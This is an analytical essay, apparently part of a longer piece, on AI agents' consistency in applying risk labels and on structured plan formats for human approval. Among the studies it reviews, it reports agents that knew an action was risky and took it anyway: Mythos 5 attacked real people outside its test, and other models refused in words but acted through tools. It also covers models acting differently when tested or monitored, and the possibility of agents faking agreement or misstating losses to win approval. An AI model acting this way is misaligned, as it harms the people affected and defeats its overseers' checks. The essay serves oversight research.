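Certification removes the words that agents use differently. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) try to make the use of such words more consistent by defining them in much more detail. Both work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells content moderation and so has a commercial interest in the result.

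Published definitions of categories such as harassment are often one or two sentences long, and readers fill the gaps differently. Berlin and Swanda replace these definitions with longer documents they call constitutions. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long and includes required elements, decision rules, notes on borderline cases and worked examples. A language model reads the whole document every time it labels a conversation.

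Berlin and Swanda treat disagreement between models as a sign that a constitution is incomplete. To improve the document, they have models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI system finds the passage responsible and drafts a change, and a person decides whether to accept it. The models then label the conversations again to check whether the change worked. Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies because models from one family may share biases and agree for that reason.

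The table covers three categories tested on real ChatGPT conversations. It shows how many times per 1,000 conversations another model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone intended the harm in question. The first figure in each cell is for a one-paragraph definition and the second is for the constitution.

| Model compared with Opus 4.6 | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
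|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |

GPT-5.4 Mini's disagreements on harassment fell from 22.9 to 0.4, which is the headline 57-fold reduction. Its disagreements on non-violent crime fell by a factor of less than three. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models from OpenAI tested here, still disagreed far more often than the others. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, Nano flagged something that Opus did not, often because it reacted to a harmful keyword and did not apply the exceptions that followed.

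Some of the improvement may come from narrowing the categories. Berlin and Swanda attribute the reduction to explicit exclusions, such as insults aimed at the AI or at fictional characters. Excluding more cases leaves fewer to disagree about. Under the constitution, some categories had very few positive cases, as few as 16 for harassment. The company may still want a narrower definition, but a low disagreement rate can't show that the definition covers the right cases.

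Berlin and Swanda also had three human annotators and three leading models read the same constitutions and label 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. The table gives, for each group, the number of conversations per 1,000 on which its three members disagreed about intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
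| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The difference for harassment is about two of the 392 conversations, but it is large for non-violent crime. This is partly because people often put a conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda think more training would help with some of the annotators' other mistakes, but that retraining everyone after each revision would cost too much, whereas a model can just be given the new version.

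A small workshop needs a short code of practice because nobody there will reread 300 lines before each job. A language model can reread that much, which makes it easier to pass on a term along with the analysis behind it. But the sender has to share the document, and Berlin and Swanda have not published theirs because the examples could help people cause harm. Other researchers can copy the format but can't check the definitions.

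Even the leading models still disagreed on some cases. In most of the disagreements that Berlin and Swanda examined by hand, the models cited real but different passages in the constitution. The constitutions contain hundreds of lines of definitions, but difficult cases still depended on grades of caution such as "HIGH" and "MODERATE", which the models interpreted differently.

### Medical advice

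Detailed rules have worked less well in medicine. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three models judge 1,200 answers to patients' questions. The judges used the same written rules to identify six kinds of risky language and rate how serious the harm could be if the patient acted on it. Doshi measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

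| Kind of language | Agreement on severity |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs that should not be combined | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-alert medicines, such as insulin | 0.19 |

Alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance, which hid the problem at the payments company. The two agents there disagreed on only 3% of payments, but their alpha would be about 0.38.

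Doshi attributes the two low scores to the clinical judgement these categories require, but the rules for both were fairly mechanical. The judges had an official list of high-alert medicines, and they were supposed to count a definite claim as overconfident only if no approved hedge, such as "might", appeared in the same or an adjacent sentence. All three judges, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are small or old by current standards, and they may have applied the rules as carelessly as GPT-5.4 Nano applied the constitutions. Stronger judges might agree more often, but Doshi did not test any and had not yet finished comparing the judges with clinicians.

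### Four different achievements

A company that lets two agents assess risk usually needs more from them than agreement on labels.

| Achievement | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with each other | Two agents' labels for the same cases |
| Agreeing with people | The agents' labels and people's labels |
| Being right | The labels and what later happens |
| Acting accordingly | An agent's label and what the same agent then does |

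An agent can manage any of these without the others. For example, two agents that have both learned to overlook bribery would agree with each other about a corrupt payment, and with a human colleague who also overlooks it, but all three would be wrong.

### Lower ratings than the professionals'

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, compared models with people directly. They invented a company that wanted to assess the security of a business partner, and wrote the partner's answers to 18 questions on topics such as backups and staff training. Fifty security and IT professionals and five models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10.

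The professionals' average rating was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94. The two sets of ratings still had a correlation of 0.81, so the models' ratings mostly matched the professionals' on which answers were more worrying. Four of the five models had averages between 1.50 and 1.87, closer to each other than to the professionals' average, so a test of agreement among those four would have missed how much they differed from the professionals.

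Highly correlated ratings can still lead to different decisions if the company acts on a fixed threshold. If it investigated every answer with an average rating of at least 3, it would investigate 17 of the 18 answers using the professionals' ratings but only three using the models'.

The study by Pinto and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that the models underestimated the risk. The partner was fictional, so there was no real outcome to compare the ratings with. The instructions defined only the ends of the scale, with 0 as low risk and 10 as high risk. The models may have assessed the risk as the professionals did but used lower numbers for it.

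The professionals didn't agree among themselves either. Their ratings of a typical answer had a standard deviation of 2.44, larger than the gap of 1.66 between the two averages. Senior staff and specialists averaged 3.87, and everyone else averaged 3.12. ChatGPT 5, at 2.92, did not differ significantly from the less senior group, so whether a model agrees with people depends on which people the company asks.

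An operational definition would make the comparison more useful. If a rating of 3 meant a 5% chance of a serious breach within a year, the company could check the ratings against events, as bank supervisors check Value at Risk. It would need a lot of data, because a company with 18 partners, each with a 5% chance of a breach, would see only about one breach a year.

### Knowing a risk and taking it anyway

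An agent may label a risk correctly and still take it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from the same 328 situations. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

| Test | What the model has to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether a short description of the action is risky | Over 98% |
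| Identification | Find the risk in a full record of an agent's work | 60–88% |
| Execution | Take over the task before the risky step and continue safely | 5–26% |

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every situation in the knowledge test was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The researchers also chose situations in which agents had already done something risky, which made a low score on the execution test more likely. Most of the models date from 2024.

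Tang and colleagues had the model behind each agent review every proposed action before the agent carried it out, using a short, abstract description of the situation. With this review, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test rose from 18% to 80%, and GPT-4o's rose from 9% to 72%. Evidently, the models could apply knowledge in review that they did not apply while working.

Newer models have the same problem. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. AISI researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that they gave the model more and more evidence that its target was a real person outside the test. When they asked it directly, it increasingly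 said that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed, but when they let it continue the task with the same evidence, it carried on with the attack in every run. It stopped in most runs only after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still went ahead in 3 of 25.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often took actions that they said, when asked, would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

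The models' written reasoning suggests one cause. They explicitly considered whether they might harm someone in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the rest, the agent may never have considered whether the term "harmful" applied. Mythos 5 also tended to conclude, on poor evidence, that its target was simulated. Certifying a word would not help with either problem, because the agent has to apply the word before it can act on it.

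*Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse a request in words but carry it out anyway through a software tool. For example, a model may decline to explain how to access patients' records and then retrieve them from a database. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the gap between models' moral judgements and their behaviour grows sharply when they work as autonomous agents.

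Asking an agent how cautious it is doesn't seem very useful either. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models' descriptions of their own attitude to risk had little connection with the risks they took. People's answers to questionnaires are also only weakly related to their choices in experiments. Employers don't usually rely on such answers alone, since they can also look at what a person has done.

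### Answering honestly when tested

Certification depends on agents giving the same verdicts in the test as they would at work. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile agent could pretend to agree, get its term certified and exploit the difference later. They think this is probably beyond current models, because the agent would have to recognise the test, work out how its answers would affect what it could do afterwards, deceive consistently and then switch back.

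Models no longer seem to have much trouble recognising when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation. AISI reported in December 2026 that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

An agent that is more careful when it suspects a test can spoil the results, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Claude Opus 5.5, the only one of the seven models that did not attack in the simulation, also wrote more often that it might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain its better behaviour, since models that suspected a test generally didn't attack. They can't tell how it would behave if it were sure nobody was testing it.

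For more capable agents, Schoenegger and colleagues suggest testing at random times and keeping some test events secret. This makes a test harder to predict, but an agent may still recognise the questions, because nobody asks it during normal work whether "high-risk" applies to each of 100 payments in a row.

The payments company can also compare the verdicts in the ledger with the payments that the execution agent flags at work. If the agent labels 40 in every 1,000 payments high-risk during the test but flags only 10 in every 1,000 similar payments at work, the company can withdraw the certificate without deciding whether the agent lied, forgot to apply the term, or knew the risk and ignored it.

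## Proposals for describing an agent's plan and its risks

Even if two agents apply "high-risk" alike, a person who has to approve a plan needs more than the label. Many coding agents now have a plan mode, in which the agent writes out what it intends to do and waits for approval. Suppose a company asks such an agent to move its customer database to a new format overnight. (The example and its figures are an illustration.) The agent writes:

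> I'm ready to move the customer database to the new format tonight. The script worked in testing and there is a backup. The website may be unavailable for a while, and I'll remove the old database once everything has moved. The risk is low. Shall I go ahead?

The message leaves the manager with six questions.

1. What are the steps, and when does each one happen?
2. Which of them can nobody undo? Removing the old database may be one, depending on the backup.
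3. What is the worst loss that could credibly happen?
4. How likely is it? "Low" could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.
5. What does that estimate rest on? The test may have covered the whole database or ten records.
6. When will the agent stop and ask?

### One score from several ratings

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose giving each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. A language model, sometimes with a person's help, rates the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy and reversibility. The score is a weighted average:

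score = 100 × sum of (weight × rating) ÷ sum of weights

Under the sample cut-offs, the agent may go ahead if the score is below 30. Between 30 and 60 it needs safeguards, and at 60 or above it has to ask a person.

In the paper's example, an agent signing up for a website account scores 58, so it pauses to confirm the user's email address and identity. The paper gives three of the ratings (0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility) but not the other ratings or the weights, so readers can't recalculate the score.

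The same five dimensions can be applied to the database plan. Suppose the language model gives it the worst rating, 1.0, on reversibility because the agent will delete the old database, and 0.1 on consent, autonomy, privacy and knock-on effects. With equal weights:

score = 100 × (1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 28

The agent may therefore delete the database without asking. If reversibility counts double, the score rises to 100 × 2.4 ÷ 6 = 40 and the agent needs safeguards, so the outcome depends on a weight that nobody has agreed on. If the agent instead keeps the old database, its reversibility rating might fall to 0.1 and its score to 10. Without the double weight, both versions of the plan are "low", although the manager would care a lot about the difference. Averaging lets good privacy offset an irreversible deletion, even though it doesn't help recover the lost records.

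AURA also reports how unevenly the ratings are spread. For the plan with the deletion, this figure would be 72 out of 100, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing the outliers when a low score comes with a large spread. The company would catch the problem if it acted on both numbers. But their example lists the spread under "uncertainty", which is misleading because the spread would be zero if the language model had no basis for its ratings and guessed 0.5 on every dimension.

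### Grading the agent

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) adapts the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Its version lists what an agent is allowed to do, including its tools and credentials, what it remembers and which actions need approval. It also grades the agent's autonomy on an "A" scale and its most dangerous tool on a "T" scale. The paper doesn't define each grade, so two reviewers might grade the same agent differently.

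Dutta and Moharir tried the format on 13 open-source agents. Seven had at least A3 autonomy and a T4 tool, a combination they treat as a priority for review. They also calculated a risk score out of 100 for each agent from the two grades and four other factors, such as the sensitivity of the data. The average score was 53.5, and AutoGPT had the highest, 71.0.

A second formula ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but the two formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "Elevated", to only six of the 13 agents (46%). The scores are therefore more useful for deciding which agent to review first than for a rule that depends on the label. Dutta and Moharir also recommend using them to set the order of review.

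They also made 33 changes to the agents' entries, such as adding a tool or turning off logging, and their software detected all of them. But the software only compares declarations, so it would miss a new tool that nobody declared.

These grades describe what an agent can do, just as the four hints in the Model Context Protocol describe what a tool can do. The company's database agent would have the same grades even on a night when it only counted the records.

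### Putting a price on failure

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating users when an agent fails. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that states the task, the fee, the deadline and what counts as success. The fee stays in a locked account until an evaluator has checked the result. If the agent has to handle the user's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter can insure that money.

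In their example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges the user a premium of $0.20 and makes the provider put up $1, which the provider can lose if the exchange fails. The underwriter could then lose the remaining $9, so it breaks even if the chance of failure is:

$0.20 ÷ $9 ≈ 2.2%, or about 1 in 45

An underwriter that wants a profit must believe that the chance of a claim is lower than the premium divided by the payout. The premium therefore gives the user a rough upper limit on the underwriter's estimate. Unlike an agent that writes "the risk is low", the underwriter loses money if it guesses too low.

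If the user declines the insurance, the money is released only after a person signs to accept the full risk. If the user buys it, a person has to agree to the premium, but the underwriter can then approve the release in that person's place.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged exactly its expected losses, insurance cut users' average losses by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. Adding 10% to the premium kept it solvent. In another run, the underwriter overlooked every risk and so charged nothing. In that run, 82% of users took the insurance, and the underwriter lost far more. A low premium may therefore mean that the underwriter has underestimated the risk. Because the failure rates were invented, the simulation shows how the rules interact rather than what insurance would cost.

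A company could insure lost orders in this way, but Hua and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to price some harms, including defamation and loss of privacy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers should help write standards for agents, partly because a widely used standard settles expectations about what counts as reasonable risk management.

### Levels of autonomy and who pays

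Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy to help courts decide who should pay for an uninsured loss. The proposal is modeled on British law on self-driving vehicles, which moves liability from the user to the maker or software developer when the vehicle drives itself. The user would mostly be liable for a level 1 agent, while developers would bear more of the liability for a level 5 agent.

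The proposal is unclear about when responsibility starts to shift away from the user. In the summary this happens at level 3, but in the main text it happens at level 4. Interface acknowledges that measuring an agent's level is an unsolved problem, so a court might struggle to decide which side of that line the database agent falls on. Even at level 5, Interface wants users to keep some responsibility, because they might otherwise deploy agents carelessly.

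*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It also suggests certificates that would state an agent's level. The manager in the example is an approver, so the agent is at level 4.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. On Feng and colleagues' scale, level 2 means that the user is a collaborator. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), it means that a system can do a range of automated tasks, which doesn't specify the user's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several such scales.

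### What each proposal tells the approver

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a code editor extension that has the agent list in its plan its assumptions with the evidence for each, the sources it couldn't inspect, and the checks that end each phase of the work. For any assumption without evidence from the company's code, the agent must either plan a check or state what happens if the assumption is false.

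| | AURA | AgentRiskBOM | Agentic Risk Standard | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | One action at a time | No | The task only | Yes |
| What cannot be undone | One rating within the score | Side effects of each tool | No | No separate field |
| Worst credible loss | No | No | The sum of money at stake | Only the effect of a false assumption |
| Likelihood | Mixed into the score | No | Implied by the premium | No |
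| Basis of the estimate | Reasons for the ratings, if requested | No | Left to the underwriter | Evidence for each assumption |
| When the agent asks | When the score is high | Lists the approvals required | Before uninsured money moves | Before starting, and at checks reserved for people |

Autonomy levels address only the last row, and only in general terms. None of the proposals gives the approver a likelihood as a separate number.

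### The database plan with defined fields

A company could combine the useful parts. This second version of the agent's message is also an illustration.

| Field | Agent's entry | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 01:00 pause orders; 01:10 back up; 01:30 copy 400,000 records; 03:30 switch the website over; 04:30 delete the old database | Compare the list with the log afterwards |
| Cannot be undone | The deletion, if the backup is faulty | Restore the backup on a spare machine |
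| Worst credible loss | All orders since the last tested backup: 2,000 orders, about £60,000 | **No agreed test** |
| Likelihood | 1 in 200 | **No agreed test** |
| Basis | Three successful rehearsals, each with 4,000 records | Check the rehearsal logs; **no agreed test** of whether three are enough |
| Stop and ask | If the record counts differ, or copying runs past 03:30 | Cause each problem in a rehearsal |
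| Not checked | The invoicing program, which the agent could not open | **No agreed test** of whether the list is complete |

The manager can now approve the first four steps and have the agent keep the old database for another week. If £60,000 is more than the manager is allowed to risk, the decision goes to a director. The manager can also see that the rehearsals don't support the figure of 1 in 200. Even if the move failed 60% of the time, three rehearsals would all succeed about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The manager could reasonably ask for a rehearsal with all 400,000 records.

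Other agents can act on the fields too. The backup agent can restore tonight's copy and report before 04:30 whether it works. The invoicing agent can wait until morning. An access-control program can withhold permission to delete anything until the manager agrees. None of them could have done much with "the risk is low". The agents would still need to agree on what counts as a successful rehearsal, so the company could certify that term first.

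The stopping conditions cover only problems that somebody foresaw. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets out a more general rule, under which an agent must ask about any important choice it finds unresolved in its plan before doing work that depends on that choice.

### Do people judge structured plans better?

People are poor at spotting bad plans, and letting them edit the plans doesn't seem to help much. In an experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Only some participants could edit the plans.

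Only 3% to 27% of participants in each group judged the plan correctly on the tasks with flawed plans, compared with 75% to 97% on the other tasks. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have been right half the time, and the participants who couldn't edit the plans averaged 50% to 51%. Those who could edit did no better and often made the correct plans worse. They did improve one flawed plan, in which the agent had put two currency trades into a single step and would have carried out only one. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, but people may still be about as willing to trust a plausible plan.

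Felder and colleagues tested a more elaborate structure. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Average time reviewing and revising | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
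| Willingness to let the agent proceed (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |

With Waypoint plans, developers asked better questions and were more willing to approve, but their scores on a short comprehension quiz were not significantly different from those with ordinary plans. The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 plans. The agents followed 31 of the 33 assessable requests that developers had added to Waypoint plans, and 11 of the 18 added to ordinary plans. Every result passed the researchers' tests of the required features, but so did 16 versions built with no plan, so the tests were too easy to show whether better review led to better software.

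*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 people checked an agent's finished work, half of which was wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they judged 77% of the answers correctly, compared with 73% without it, a difference of two answers out of 48. They also found errors faster with the list, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, the list made them more confident in their wrong judgment, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

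A person can also actively review an agent's work without checking the right thing. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied.

Involving people earlier may help. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a trial in which 16 people could inspect and change each step as a spreadsheet agent worked. They caught errors that a review at the end would have missed, although reviewing each step takes more time than approving a plan once.

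None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing uncertainty. Waypoint marks assumptions that lack evidence, but Felder and colleagues tested this feature only in combination with its other features. They cite earlier research in which showing uncertainty changed how programmers inspected generated code, but judging a plan is a different task. So far, there is better evidence that structure changes what people ask than that it improves their decisions.

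### Objections to fixed fields

A manager who sees the same seven fields every night may stop reading them. One developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues said they had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Five of the ten people interviewed had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that approvers already have to follow a long plan, remember what the agent has done and judge each decision as an expert would, so extra fields could make the job harder.

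Programs can do some of the manager's checking. If software restores the backup and blocks the deletion until the restoration succeeds, the manager only has to judge the fields that no program can test. Waypoint treats each assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it, which saves the developer from clicking on every one but makes it easy to accept one without noticing.

More seriously, an agent might write whatever gets its plan approved. J.P. Morgan's traders got back under their risk limit when the bank adopted a model that produced a lower Value at Risk, and an agent could likewise enter £6,000 instead of £60,000. An agent could also mislead without lying. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their list on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly judged to be met appeared with a green tick.

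The best defence is to get the entries from sources other than the agent. The backup system can show when someone last restored a backup, and the order system can show how many orders are at risk. An underwriter has its own reason to doubt a low estimate. Outside sources are less useful for likelihood, because the agent may be the only party that has studied the script.

Fixed fields can also miss dangers their designers didn't foresee. AURA lets users add dimensions, but its score is an average, so a new dimension with a low rating can mask a problem in the others. If the company added a sixth dimension to the assessment of the database plan and the language model rated it 0.1, the score would fall from 28 to 25.

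A free-text field where the agent states what it did not check is more promising. A developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. No list of standard risks would have included that restriction, but a note that the agent hadn't seen the other team's documents might have prompted someone to ask about them. With such a note, the manager in the database example can phone the finance department about the invoicing program before 01:00.
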